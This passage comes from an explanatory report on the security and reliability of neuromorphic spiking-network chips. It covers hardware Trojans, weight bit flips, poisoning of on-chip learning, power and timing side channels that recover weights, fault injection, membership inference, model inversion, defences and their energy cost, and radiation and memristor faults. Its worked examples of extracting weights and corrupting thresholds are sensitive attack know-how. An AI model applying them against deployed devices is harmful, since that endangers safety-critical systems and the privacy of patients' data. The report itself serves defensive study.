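In simulation, a permanently firing neuron in a well-chosen layer reduced accuracy by 89 percentage points on N-MNIST, 77 on gestures and 72 on spoken digits. Raptis and colleagues then built the Trojan into a spiking processor that recognised playing-card suits from event-camera data. The processor ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable digital circuits. Activating the Trojan made the network classify every card as hearts, which reduced accuracy from 85 to 25 per cent, no better than guessing among four suits. The team also designed a version for analog neurons but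 tested it only in a circuit simulation.

The Trojan added 62 logic blocks to the FPGA design's 44,704, or about 0.14 per cent. It added 1 milliwatt to a total of about 3.5 watts, or 0.03 per cent. That milliwatt would be a larger share of the total on a low-power chip, since the Xylo seizure detector described earlier used less than 1 milliwatt in all. The Trojan should need less power if it is manufactured directly in silicon, but the FPGA percentage doesn't show how noticeable it would be on a small sensor chip.

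Finding such a Trojan is difficult. Raptis and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search of the N-MNIST network would need about 18 million test inputs if the secret pattern were ten steps long. If each input took two minutes to design, about as long as the gesture trigger took, one computer would need roughly 70 years. Testing only the most critical neurons would shorten the search but could miss the Trojan.

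Photographing a chip's layers means taking it apart, which destroys it, and the photographs reveal little about other chips if the factory altered only some of them. A designer could also put the same extra circuit in every core and enable only one, so no core would stand out. Electrical measurements often rely on a trusted chip for comparison, which the buyer may not have. Scans of heat, light or electromagnetic emission can work without one.

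Two other defences would operate while the device runs. A monitor could raise an alarm when a neuron fires continuously, but chips often lack the circuits to record internal spikes, and a malicious designer could falsify the spike count. A filter could block inputs that look unlike normal sensor data, but it would have to let through unusual real scenes, such as sudden glare on a road.

A cheaper defence might be for the buyer to use independent software to place the network's neurons on the chip. If the neurons ended up in different positions, the prepared input would probably no longer produce the secret pattern at the altered neuron. Raptis and colleagues did not test this, and it would fail if the attacker could predict the new positions.

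### NeuroAttack and flipped weight bits

*NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier Trojan that changes stored weights instead of forcing a neuron to fire. The attacker adds specially designed noise to an image to make one target neuron unusually active. When that neuron's spike count passes a threshold, hidden circuits flip selected bits in the network's weights.

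Flipping a few well-chosen bits can ruin a network's accuracy. About 30 flips did so in two networks that recognised handwritten digits, and four reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79 per cent to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Venceslai and colleagues estimate that the switching circuits would need about 540 transistors for 30 bits or 72 for four, plus a counter and a comparator.

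The table shows how often the target neuron passed the threshold on 10,000 test images, with and without the added noise.

| Network and target layer | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 10,000 | 0 |
| Digits, second convolutional layer | 7,585 | 5 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 9,904 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, first convolutional layer | 10,000 | 4 |

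Even rare accidental activations could expose the Trojan. At ten decisions a second, 15 in 10,000 is one every 67 seconds or so.

The evidence that NeuroAttack works on spiking networks is less direct than the evidence for the FPGA Trojan. Venceslai and colleagues developed the attack using conventional networks and argued that it carries over because a converted network's firing rates follow the original network's values. They built no hardware and used still images. NeuroAttack's counter resets after each input, so the attacker must add the noise every time, whereas one activation of the FPGA Trojan affects all later inputs. Restarting the device would probably clear the latch that stores the activation, but the attacker could trigger the Trojan again.

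A checksum of the weight file cannot detect either Trojan, because neither changes the file. Reading the weights back from the chip's memory may not reveal NeuroAttack, because its circuits are between the memory and the neurons and do nothing until triggered.

### Chips that keep learning

A chip that learns after installation can go wrong even if its original weights and circuits were sound. One common learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one. An attacker who controls part of the input can make neurons fire with this timing and so strengthen the connections between them.

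The neuron from the earlier worked example shows how this could happen. With a weight of 0.4, it stays silent when spikes arrive at steps 1 and 3 but fires when they arrive at steps 1, 2 and 3. Suppose each burst of three spikes raises the weight by 0.01. After 16 bursts the weight is 0.56, and spikes at steps 1 and 3 bring the potential to about 1.01, just over the threshold. The neuron now fires for an input that did not trigger it before, and will keep doing so after the attacker leaves unless later learning reverses the change.

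Most of the evidence for this threat concerns how input changes a chip's stored weights. Sorrentino and colleagues summarise an analysis by Nazari and colleagues, who identify poisoned samples as a danger to on-chip learning because they distort weight updates. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) reports measurements on physical learning circuits in which random spike trains switched stored weights between low and high states. Those experiments studied normal learning, so they do not show how easily an attacker could steer a complete network towards a dangerous error. Researchers could test this by feeding corrupted sensor input to a learning chip and measuring how long it takes until the network misses a pedestrian or a seizure.

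The simplest defence is to lock the weights once the device has passed its safety tests. This stops poisoning through the learning rule, but also prevents useful adaptation, such as the robot arm on Loihi adjusting to a heavy load. A compromise would be to allow learning only in the last layer, limit how far each weight can move from its approved value, and repeat the safety tests before making any change permanent. Nazari and colleagues propose adversarial training and checks on the input. An attacker could still keep each change small enough to pass those checks, so the tests would need to measure the total drift over weeks of use as well as the effect of a single bad input.

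## What can an attacker with access to the hardware learn or alter?

An attacker who measures a chip's power use can learn how many of its neurons are firing. In some experiments, such measurements also revealed a spiking network's weights and thresholds. Disturbing the power supply can make the network give wrong answers. The strongest evidence comes from networks built on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips used in the Trojan experiment. Sorrentino and colleagues, who surveyed work up to June 2026, list the transfer of these attacks to Loihi and TrueNorth as a research gap.

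Most of the attacks require physical possession of the device. An attacker could realistically get hold of a downed drone, a stolen wearable or a product that anyone can buy.

### Why spikes leak information

Both spiking and conventional networks can leak information through side channels, such as a device's power use, timing, heat or electromagnetic emission. Sorrentino and colleagues describe MERCURY, an attack that used voltage fluctuations on an FPGA version of an Nvidia accelerator to recover the layer structure of conventional networks with an error rate below 1 per cent.

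Spiking chips leak information more directly because the work they do depends on their spikes, which depend on the input and the weights. At Intel's figure of 23.6 picojoules per connection for the first Loihi, a neuron with 128 outgoing connections uses about 3 nanojoules to deliver one spike, and none when it does not spike.

The neuron from the earlier worked example shows how an attacker could use these small pulses to work out a weight. Suppose the attacker does not know the weight w, but knows the leak factor (0.9) and the threshold (1), chooses the input spikes and can see when the neuron fires.

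| Input spikes at steps | What the attacker observes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Fires at step 3 | 2.71w is at least 1 and 1.9w is below 1, so w is between 0.369 and 0.526 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Fires at step 4 | 2.539w is at least 1, so w is at least 0.394 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | Stays silent | 2.466w is below 1, so w is below 0.406 |

Using three short inputs, the attacker can estimate that a weight with a true value of 0.4 lies between 0.394 and 0.406. On a real chip, many neurons fire at about the same time, so the attacker also has to work out which pulse came from which neuron.

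### Recovering weights from timing and power

Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues tested the two halves of such an attack separately in *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks* (2021). They used the Izhikevich neuron, a two-equation model that behaves more like a biological neuron than the leaky model does.

For the timing half, they simulated one neuron at five input rates with every possible weight and recorded how often it fired. They then used this table to look up an unknown weight from the input and output rates, and got the right answer for all three weights they tested (80, 300 and 512). Weights below 50 never made the neuron fire, so this method cannot tell them apart.

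An attacker cannot normally see the output of neurons inside a network, but the chip's power use can reveal how many fire at once. Garaffa and colleagues ran up to 60 neurons on an FPGA, measured the supply current and trained a conventional neural network to estimate from it how many neurons had fired at once, from zero to five. The estimates were always correct when the FPGA held five neurons or fewer. With 15 to 60 neurons, accuracy on new measurements was between 75 and 95 per cent.

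The Delft group outlined how an attacker might recover a network's first layer and left deeper layers to future work. They did not combine the two halves of the attack to steal a complete network. A spike count does not show which neurons fired, and the neurons they counted all had the same weight and input, unlike those in a trained network.

In *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025) recovered the weights and thresholds of a feedforward spiking network and checked the method by measuring electromagnetic emission from small areas of an FPGA. Measuring a small area probably helps to separate signals from neurons that a power reading of the whole chip would mix together.

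Sorrentino and colleagues describe a third FPGA experiment, in which Goswami, Das and Suri tested a two-layer network and then large convolutional ones trained on pictures of clothing. The measured power revealed how many neurons were firing and gave clues about whether weights were positive or negative. Choosing inputs that made the chip use the most energy made the network's internal behaviour easier to infer.

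Analog neurons also leak information through their supply current, at least in simulation. In *SCANN*, Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues (2023) simulated a circuit with two layers of three neurons. Every spike produced a pair of pulses in the supply current, and the neurons' own spikes produced taller pulses than the input spikes did. An attacker probing the power pin could therefore see when the first layer fired and when the second followed.

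Weaker connections, higher thresholds and larger capacitors all delayed the second layer, so an attacker could not identify the cause from a late spike alone. Average power rose steadily with the number of neurons per layer and revealed what share of the connections were weak, but not the value of each weight. To interpret the readings, the attacker would need simulations or test chips with known settings. The network in *SCANN* also ran in isolation, whereas on a real chip other circuits would add noise to the same power supply.

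| Experiment | Platform | Measurements | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garaffa and colleagues, timing | Simulated digital neuron | 131,072 runs to build the table; 500 test inputs per weight | All three test weights |
| Garaffa and colleagues, power | FPGA | Supply current, a billion samples a second | Number of simultaneous spikes, 89% correct overall |
| Goswami, Das and Suri | FPGA | Power under chosen inputs | Number of firing neurons; clues to the signs of weights |
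| Probst and colleagues | FPGA | Local electromagnetic emission | Weights and thresholds |
| Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues | Simulated analog circuit | Supply current over 25 to 100 microseconds | Neurons per layer; clues to weights and thresholds |

The number of power recordings an attack needs is still unclear. Garaffa and colleagues do not say how many they used to train their classifier, and the survey gives no number for Suri's group. The number matters because a thief who keeps a captured drone can record for weeks, while a visitor alone with a medical device may have only a few minutes.

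Garaffa and colleagues argue that their analysis would apply to Loihi and TrueNorth because those chips are also digital and their neurons also fire when a stored value passes a threshold. But the FPGA test used only 60 neurons, and a full Loihi runs about two thousand times as many, so far more activity would overlap.

Stealing a network saves the thief the cost of training one. For a safety-critical device, the greater danger is that theft gives a black-box attacker white-box access, which makes it possible to prepare adversarial patches or sponge patterns on an ordinary computer. Sometimes an attacker may need only the power readings. In simulations by Merkel and Su, which Sorrentino and colleagues also describe, the power profile of a memory array helped an attacker design misleading inputs without knowing the training data.

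An attacker may be able to recover weights even after they have been deleted. The survey cites measurements by Mahmod and colleagues on several ordinary commercial devices, in which data stored for a long time aged the transistors of the memory cells unevenly, so the pattern in which the cells later powered up revealed the data. Nobody seems to have tried this on a neuromorphic chip, but a sensor that holds the same weights in the same cells for years would be a natural target.

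### Disturbing the power supply

Fault injection means causing hardware errors on purpose. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2022 conference paper by Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, studies two ways to inject faults into analog neurons. An attacker who controls the external power supply affects the whole chip, while a laser briefly disturbs one part of it.

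Both can change the size of the spikes and the threshold at which neurons fire. In the worked example, if each spike shrinks by a fifth, it adds 0.32 instead of 0.4 to the potential. Three spikes in a row then raise the potential to only about 0.87, below the threshold of 1, so a neuron that should fire does not. If the threshold instead drops to 0.7, the neuron that received two spikes and reached only 0.724 fires when it should not.

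The attacks were tested on handwritten digit recognition, with anywhere from none to all of a layer affected. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 85.65 per cent, to at most about 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among ten digits. The attacker needed neither the training data nor knowledge of the network's design, so these attacks are much less demanding than the white-box attacks described earlier. But Sorrentino and colleagues see limited evidence that such attacks are physically feasible.

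An attacker who can reach the power supply could usually switch the device off, but disturbing the supply is worse if the device keeps running and seems to work normally while producing wrong outputs. Disturbances are also a concern when the supply is shared, for instance when a drone's vision chip draws on the same battery as another maker's equipment.

### Flipping bits in thresholds and weights

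Digital chips store each threshold as a number, so changing one bit can change how a neuron behaves until something rewrites the memory. Suppose a chip stores a threshold of 1 as the whole number 100, which is 01100100 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 64 leaves 36, a threshold of 0.36. The example neuron, with its weight of 0.4, now fires at every input spike, so three spikes in a row produce three output spikes instead of one. Flipping the bit worth 128 instead raises the threshold to 2.28, and the same three spikes produce no output.

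An attacker who lowers neurons' firing thresholds could waste energy continuously, without the altered input that a sponge attack needs. The attacker would have to choose the neurons carefully, because extra spikes can change the network's answers and expose the attack. Idle power would limit the rise in total consumption, as it does for sponge attacks.

To flip a bit, the attacker needs write access to the memory or a physical way to disturb it. NeuroHammer, a simulated attack that Sorrentino and colleagues describe, uses heat to change the values stored in memristors, devices that store a value as resistance and that some experimental chips use to hold weights. Memristors sit close together in a grid, and repeated access to one warms the cells beside it until their stored values change. The idea comes from RowHammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory in which repeated access to some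 cells corrupts their neighbours.

In the simulation, NeuroHammer flipped 70 per cent of the targeted cells in fewer than 10,000 accesses. In a later simulation of a complete memory system, it took more than 40,000 writes to cause a fault. The results depend heavily on the cells' shape and materials and on how well heat passes between them. Neither simulation was checked against a physical memory.

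NeuroHammer also depends on repeated writes to neighbouring cells. A device that only runs a trained network reads its weights but rarely writes them, which would leave an attacker few opportunities. A chip that learns while it runs or is shared by several programs would be more exposed. Loihi and TrueNorth store their weights in conventional digital memory, so the attack does not apply to them directly.

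### Was this person's record in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in a network's training data. It works because networks often respond more confidently to examples they have trained on. Researchers score the attack by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

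Spyrou and colleagues trained spiking and conventional versions of the same networks with the same settings, then attacked both. The spiking version scored lower in all 14 comparisons, meaning it leaked less. The table shows four of these comparisons.

| Training data and network | Conventional | Spiking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, small network | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 images, larger network (ResNet-18) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
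| CIFAR-10 images, small network | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Breast-cancer records | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa (2025) had already found the same pattern on four image collections. Sorrentino and colleagues report that spiking networks trained by simulated evolution scored 0.50 in every test, no better than guessing. Ihsen Alouani co-wrote both comparisons, so they are not fully independent.

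Spyrou and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing spikes and the randomness of spike coding weaken the link between the network and any single record. The spiking network may also leak less simply because it fits its training data less closely, since membership inference works best on networks that do much better on their training data than on new data. They do not report the accuracies needed to test this second explanation. They also warn that more advanced attacks may do better, much as stronger attacks reduced the apparent robustness of spiking networks to adversarial examples.

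Membership in a medical sensor's training data can reveal a diagnosis. If a company trained its detector only on people with epilepsy, showing that someone's EEG was in the training data shows that the person has epilepsy. The attacker must already have a copy of that recording. Most strangers wouldn't, but a former employer, an insurer or anyone with a leaked hospital file might. An attack with an average score of 0.55 can fail on most patients and still identify a few unusual ones with confidence.

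### Reconstructing what the network learned

Model inversion starts with a random or blank input and adjusts it until the network gives a chosen answer with high confidence. The result tends to resemble the training examples for that answer. BrainLeaks, which Sorrentino and colleagues summarise, adapted the method to spiking networks with surrogate gradients. The attack produced recognisable patterns from networks trained on digits, faces and event-camera gestures, although it worked slightly less well on spiking networks than on conventional ones.

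In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) asked whether imperfect hardware would blur the reconstructions. They assumed that the attacker has the trained network. They simulated this network on memristors and added various faults. The table gives their results for handwritten digits. Similarity compares each reconstruction with the closest real test image of the same digit, and identical images would score 1.

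| Simulated hardware | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Memristors with normal variation | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Shifted firing thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Deleted spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |
| Noisy weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |

Normal variation between memristors gave little protection. In a direct test on one digit, similarity was 0.368 in ordinary software and 0.360 on the simulated memristors. Shifted thresholds and deleted spikes reduced accuracy equally, but only the shifted thresholds improved the reconstructions, by 51.8 per cent. A developer therefore cannot use a damaged chip's accuracy to judge how much it leaks. Noise in the weights reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, a large loss in a safety-critical device.

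The scores also depend on the attack's settings. When Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues removed a term that favours smooth images, average similarity rose by about a quarter, roughly as much as when they introduced errors in the stored weights. The comparison between faults is useful because they used the same attack for each, but the absolute values are a poor guide to what a more determined attacker could reconstruct.

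The method recovers a typical example of a class, not an individual record. This is harmless for digits, but not for a face recogniser in which each class is one person. A seizure detector trained on many patients would probably reveal something like an average seizure, which identifies nobody, but a detector tuned to a single patient would probably reveal what that patient's seizures typically look like.

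Side channels can also expose the data a sensor is processing. The survey lists a simulated attack that reconstructed MRI scans from an analog accelerator's power readings, even with 20 per cent noise. A spiking seizure detector might reveal less detail but still show when a seizure happens, if its activity changes at that moment. Wearables may be easier to measure than packaged chips. Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, point out that spiking circuits on thin, flexible material have less packaging, which increases power leakage, and that the circuits' shared supply lines rule out some usual defences.

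### What protection costs in energy

Spiking chips save energy by doing little work when few neurons fire, and hiding their activity from an attacker who measures power gives up some of that saving. The simplest way to make power use independent of the input would be to do the same work at every step. If neurons normally fire at one step in ten, adding dummy work at the other nine would raise the number of synaptic operations about tenfold. Practical defences add less work but hide less of the activity.

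| Countermeasure | Purpose | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced writes to ferroelectric memory (two versions) | Hide data being written | 0.2% or 7.1% more energy |
| Dummy neurons that fire at random | Disguise power readings | About 10% more power |
| Balancing and masking in digital in-memory computing (two versions) | Hide weights and data | 89.8% or 356% more energy |
| Resized neuron circuits | Resist supply faults | 25% more power |
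| Dummy-neuron voltage detector | Detect supply faults | About 1% more power |

The first and third rows come from simulations that Sorrentino and colleagues list. The second row comes from Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues, and the last two come from Nagarajan, Li and colleagues.

Whether a chip still saves energy with these defences depends on how large its advantage was to begin with. In the drone-detection test, any defence that added more than about 20 per cent to Loihi 2's energy use would have cancelled its saving over the Jetson. For the steering network, even a 356 per cent increase would have left Loihi 2 ahead, though its advantage would have fallen from 17-fold to less than fourfold. These comparisons are rough because the defences were designed for other hardware.

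The defences with the lowest overhead also have the narrowest uses. Balanced writes do little for a network whose weights never change after installation. An attacker can average out random dummy spikes by repeating the same input, because averaging a hundred recordings reduces random variation to about a tenth. Probst and colleagues evaluated two alternatives, shuffling, which randomises the order of operations, and masking, which splits each value into random parts so that no single reading reveals it. Both need a steady supply of random numbers, which also takes energy.

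The voltage detector looks like the most worthwhile defence for a safety-critical device. It is a spare neuron whose normal behaviour is known, so a departure from that behaviour can reveal a change in the supply voltage. It would probably miss a laser aimed at another part of the chip.

Encrypting the weights protects them in storage, especially in a separate memory chip that a thief could remove and read. Sorrentino and colleagues describe SNNGX, an encryption method for spiking networks on memristor-type memory that avoids writing decrypted weights back and so adds little energy use or wear. Encryption does not stop power analysis, because the chip has to use the real weights to compute. Schemes that use fewer resources by only scrambling the weights are weaker still. The CiMSAT attack broke 90 per cent of 176 versions of such schemes for in-memory computing within 1,000 seconds.

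Device fingerprints could tie a network to one chip. Small manufacturing differences give each chip its own responses to a set of electrical tests, and the chip can turn these responses into a key for decrypting its weights. One simulated design uses 289 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit, so a 256-bit key would take about 74 picojoules, roughly the energy of three synaptic operations on the first Loihi. Reading and correcting the responses takes more energy. Correction is needed because a single wrong bit makes a key useless, and on a fabricated memristor chip, 1 per cent of the bits were wrong at 85°C, or two or three in a 256-bit key. A fingerprint would keep stolen weights from running on another chip, but it would not prevent an attacker from measuring or disturbing the original chip.

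## What happens when parts of the chip or sensor fail on their own?

A spiking network can lose many neurons with little effect, but a single neuron that fires constantly can severely reduce its accuracy. Manufacturing defects, ageing and radiation can all cause such faults. Most of the evidence comes from faults simulated in software. In the few radiation tests on physical hardware, accuracy mostly stayed stable, but one test recorded sudden failures that its software model did not fully explain.

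The 2025 review by Spyrou and colleagues reports that spiking networks tolerate many faults that are present before training, because training can work around them. A chip already installed in a car is not normally retrained this way. *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2021) warns that engineers often take fault tolerance for granted, although experiments have found AI hardware highly vulnerable to faults that appear after training. The belief that brain-like hardware tolerates damage does have a reasonable basis, since brains keep working when individual neurons die and neuromorphic chips also spread their work over many small units. AFRL lists this parallel structure among the chips' advantages for space because it supports redundancy.

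### Fault models

A fault model describes how a broken part behaves, regardless of which transistor caused the fault. *Spiking Neuron Hardware-Level Fault Modeling* (2020) derived a small set of neuron faults from simulations of individual transistors. *SpikeFI* (2024), an open-source tool, injects faults of this kind into simulated networks. The table applies the main faults to the neuron from the earlier worked example. That neuron has a leak factor of 0.9, a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 1, and it normally fires after three input spikes in a row.

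| Fault | Behaviour | Effect on the example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | Never fires | Three spikes in a row produce no output |
| Saturated neuron | Fires at every step, even without input | 300 steps of silence produce 300 output spikes |
| Shifted timing | Fires early, late or at the wrong rate | With a threshold 10% higher, it needs four spikes in a row |
| Dead connection | Passes no spikes on | Spikes on that connection add nothing |
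| Stuck connection | Every spike causes a large jump in potential | One spike makes the neuron fire, or keeps it from firing |
| Flipped weight bit | The stored weight changes | The weight becomes 0.41, 1.04 or −0.88, depending on the bit |

### Why a saturated neuron does more harm than a dead one

Suppose the neurons in a layer normally fire at 5 per cent of time steps. Over 100 steps, a dead neuron sends 5 spikes too few and a saturated one sends 95 too many. If a neuron in the next layer receives input from 100 such neurons with equal weights, one dead neuron reduces its input by 1 per cent, while one saturated neuron raises it by 19 per cent.

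The extra spikes also arrive without a break. If the saturated neuron's connection has a weight of 0.4, the potential of the next neuron climbs to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.084, so that neuron fires at every third step even when the sensor sends nothing. With a weight of only 0.05, the potential levels off where the leak balances the input:

w / (1 − β) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5

This potential is too low to make the neuron fire, but it keeps the neuron halfway to its threshold. Real spikes at steps 1 and 3 raised the healthy neuron's potential to only 0.724, so it stayed silent. With the fault, the same spikes raise the potential to about 1.22, and the neuron fires. On a chip without the leak, even the weak connection would make the neuron fire every 20 steps.

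Disabling the saturated neuron replaces 95 extra spikes with 5 missing ones. The network can tolerate the missing spikes if its developers trained it with dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons in each round of training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues introduced faults into two simulated networks, one neuron at a time, and measured accuracy on the test recordings. A saturated neuron in any layer could reduce accuracy, while a dead neuron did so only in the last hidden layer or the output layer. Dropout removed the effect of single dead neurons in the hidden layers. It also raised accuracy in the networks without faults, as the table shows.

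| | N-MNIST | IBM DVS Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 98.08% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy, trained with dropout | 98.31% | 87.88% |
| Dead neurons in the last hidden layer, with dropout | 40% (20 of 50) | 20% (102 of 512) |
| Effect of those dead neurons | No loss of accuracy | Accuracy still above 80% |

Dropout also protected the last hidden layer against timing faults. Without it, accuracy on gestures fell significantly when a neuron's time constant, which sets how long an input spike affects it, dropped by more than half. With dropout, changing the time constant to between 1 and 300 per cent of normal had no effect. But dropout sometimes made saturated neurons more harmful, so a network trained this way also needs a way to find and disable them.

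While looking for the best place to put their hardware Trojan, Raptis and colleagues also found that saturated neurons did more damage than dead ones. A large share of the faults they simulated did no harm. The large accuracy losses described earlier came from neurons chosen to cause the most damage, so a random fault would often do much less.

The output layer is the most exposed because it usually has only one neuron per answer. A saturated output neuron makes the network give the same answer every time, so a network for 11 gestures would be right only about one time in 11. A dead output neuron makes the network miss one gesture and leaves the others mostly unaffected. In a car, the dead neuron could be the more serious fault, even though it lowers average accuracy much less. A dead "pedestrian" neuron would make the network miss every pedestrian with no sign of a fault, whereas somebody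 would notice the constant alarm from a saturated one.

Networks that control movement have a similar weakness. The Delft landing network set the thrust by a weighted average of its output neurons. Suppose the neuron for "no change" fires at one step in ten and the neuron for +0.4 g is saturated, so it fires at every step. The average is then 0.4 / 1.1, or about 0.36 g, and the drone climbs instead of landing. *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks* (Gleyo and Girau, 2026) proposes representing each value with a population of neurons, to limit the damage when some are dead or saturated.

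### Weights and routing

Faults in single connections generally do less damage than faults in neurons, according to the 2025 review. Dead connections and those stuck at a large negative weight have only a slight effect. A connection stuck at a large positive weight is worse because it makes the next neuron fire too easily, and the extra activity spreads.

Experiments with *SpikeFI* confirmed that a flipped bit does more harm when the bit has a higher value. For example, if a chip stores the weight 0.4 as the whole number 40 (00101000 in binary), flipping the lowest bit gives 0.41, which hardly matters. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 1.04, so a single spike makes the neuron fire. In the usual format for signed numbers, the top bit is worth −128, and flipping it gives −0.88, so every spike pushes the neuron away from firing. One repair method in the review tests the memory for faulty cells,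 then rearranges the bits of each weight so that the highest ones are stored in working cells.

Tests that change only neurons and weights miss faults in the rest of the chip. *Reliability Analysis of a Spiking Neural Network Hardware Accelerator* (2022) injected bit flips into a spiking network running on an FPGA. These affected stored weights, thresholds and leak settings, as well as the routing memory, which lists where each neuron's spikes should go. Spyrou and colleagues explain that a routing fault can completely change the network's structure.

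For example, if a neuron's spikes should go to core 5 (0101 in binary), flipping the top bit sends them to core 13 (1101). The neurons on core 5 lose that input, as if the sender had failed, and unrelated neurons on core 13 receive it instead. A software simulation that treats the wiring as fixed does not cover this fault, so it can make a chip look more reliable than it is.

### Radiation

A single energetic particle can flip a stored bit, an error called a single-event upset. Wyrwas and Wilcox (2022) explain in *Radiation Effects and Analysis Lessons*, a NASA guide, that cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons that can reach the ground, so upsets are a concern for aircraft and critical computers as well as spacecraft. Particles can also cause latch-up, a short circuit that may destroy the chip.

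Radiation also gradually damages chips by shifting the voltages at which transistors switch, which could alter the timing of analog neurons. Commercial chips generally tolerate a total dose of 15,000 to 50,000 rads, according to *Radiation and Fault Tolerance for Neuromorphic Computing* (Alena, 2022). Behind a millimetre of aluminium, the dose in the space station's orbit is about 7,000 to 9,000 rads a year, so a commercial chip with that shielding might last roughly two to seven years there.

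The most detailed beam test used ODIN, an open-source spiking processor. Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, put it on an FPGA whose configuration resists radiation, so that they could attribute flipped bits to the network's memory. They exposed it to high-energy neutrons at the ChipIR facility in Britain while it classified handwritten digits with about 82 per cent accuracy.

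In just over seven hours, the beam flipped 492 bits in the memory that holds the weights. Dividing by the number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre gives the memory's cross-section, a measure of how easily radiation upsets it:

σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

In the beam, this meant one bit flip about every 46 seconds. The network used only 10 of ODIN's neurons and 3.9 per cent of the bits, so about three flips an hour affected weights in use. Natural radiation is far weaker. At the usual reference level for New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the same memory would have about one flip every 2,000 years. A chip with as much connection memory as Loihi, about 500 times more, would have one about every four years if its cells were equally sensitive. The rate is higher in aircraft and in orbit.

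Accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes, whether or not ODIN's on-chip learning was active. It dropped suddenly in two of six runs of about four hours, all with learning active. By the estimate above, only about a dozen flips would have affected the weights in use during each long run. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the drops involved faults outside the weight memory, which their simulation did not include. Wyrwas and Wilcox warn that engineers cannot easily reproduce every radiation fault by injecting errors.

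Two studies of protons, the main radiation hazard in many orbits, found little loss of performance. In the master's thesis *Radiation Resilience*, Kievits (2023) exposed a prototype with both analog and digital circuits to a proton beam and found it resistant to disturbance. *The Impact of Proton-Induced Single Events on Image Classification* examined upsets in TrueNorth and found many hidden errors but no change in overall accuracy.

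However, the upsets in TrueNorth changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. For example, a detector that misses 50 pedestrians and raises 50 false alarms in a set of 1,000 images is 90 per cent accurate. If radiation changes this to 80 misses and 20 false alarms, accuracy stays the same, but the detector misses 60 per cent more pedestrians. Radiation tests for safety-critical sensors would therefore need to report misses and false alarms separately.

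Murbach and colleagues had noted no significant single-event effects on Loihi in orbit by August 2023, although only two millimetres of aluminium shielded the chip. The 15 test runs they list add up to less than 19 hours, though testing continued afterwards. By the rule of three, 19 hours without an event is compatible with a rate as high as one every six hours. The chip's problems in the cold could also have hidden some radiation errors in the early tests. AFRL says Loihi has error-correcting memory, which may have corrected others without anyone noticing.

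Scrofano, Davis and Taggart presented a separate radiation test of Loihi at a 2024 space computing conference (IEEE, 2024). Nijsink and colleagues cite it among studies of neuromorphic processors in which the effects of radiation ranged from a small loss of accuracy to complete failure. eeNews Europe's *NASA looks to BrainChip’s spiking neural network chip for space* describes a NASA plan to evaluate how vulnerable parts of the Akida design are to radiation, but no beam results for Akida appear to have been published.

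### Memristor drift and wear

In chips that store weights in memristors, the resistances can drift over time, and reading a memristor can also change its resistance. In the worked example, the neuron fires after three spikes in a row only if the weight is at least 0.369. If drift reduces the weight by 8 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.368, the neuron no longer fires.

Memristors also cannot represent zero exactly, because some current always leaks through. If each "zero" connection passes 1 per cent of the maximum current, 100 of them active together deliver as much current to the neuron as one connection at full strength. Spyrou and colleagues describe a design that stores fewer bits in the memristors holding a weight's most significant bits, which makes those bits easier to read correctly. In simulation, it reached up to 8.8 times the accuracy of earlier designs with single-bit memristors, and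 up to 1.8 times with two-bit ones. A ratio of 8.8 means the earlier design's accuracy was below 12 per cent, so leakage had almost completely disabled it.

Memristors eventually wear out, and some become stuck at a high or low resistance. A memristor's lifespan depends on its programmed resistance and the current it carries, which varies with its position in the grid and the workload. Software can therefore extend a chip's useful life by assigning the network's most important connections to the memristors likely to last longest.

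Radiation can damage memristors too. Jacobs-Gedrim, Hughart and colleagues (2019), in *Training a Neural Network on Analog TaOx ReRAM Devices*, bombarded tantalum-oxide memristors with silicon ions and simulated the effect on image classification. They attribute the changes to missing oxygen atoms. Missing oxygen atoms also determine the resistance of this type of memristor, so radiation can change the stored weight directly.

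### Sensor faults

A hot pixel in an event camera keeps sending events when nothing changes, like a saturated neuron. A dead pixel sends none, which matters much less on a sensor with thousands of pixels. Marchisio and colleagues' dash attack, described earlier, reduced gesture-recognition accuracy to zero by making only two pixels active, so a few hot pixels in unlucky positions could be serious, though random defects would probably do less harm than deliberately chosen pixels. A device could find hot pixels by recording with the lens covered, then ignore them, just as a chip can disable a saturated neuron.

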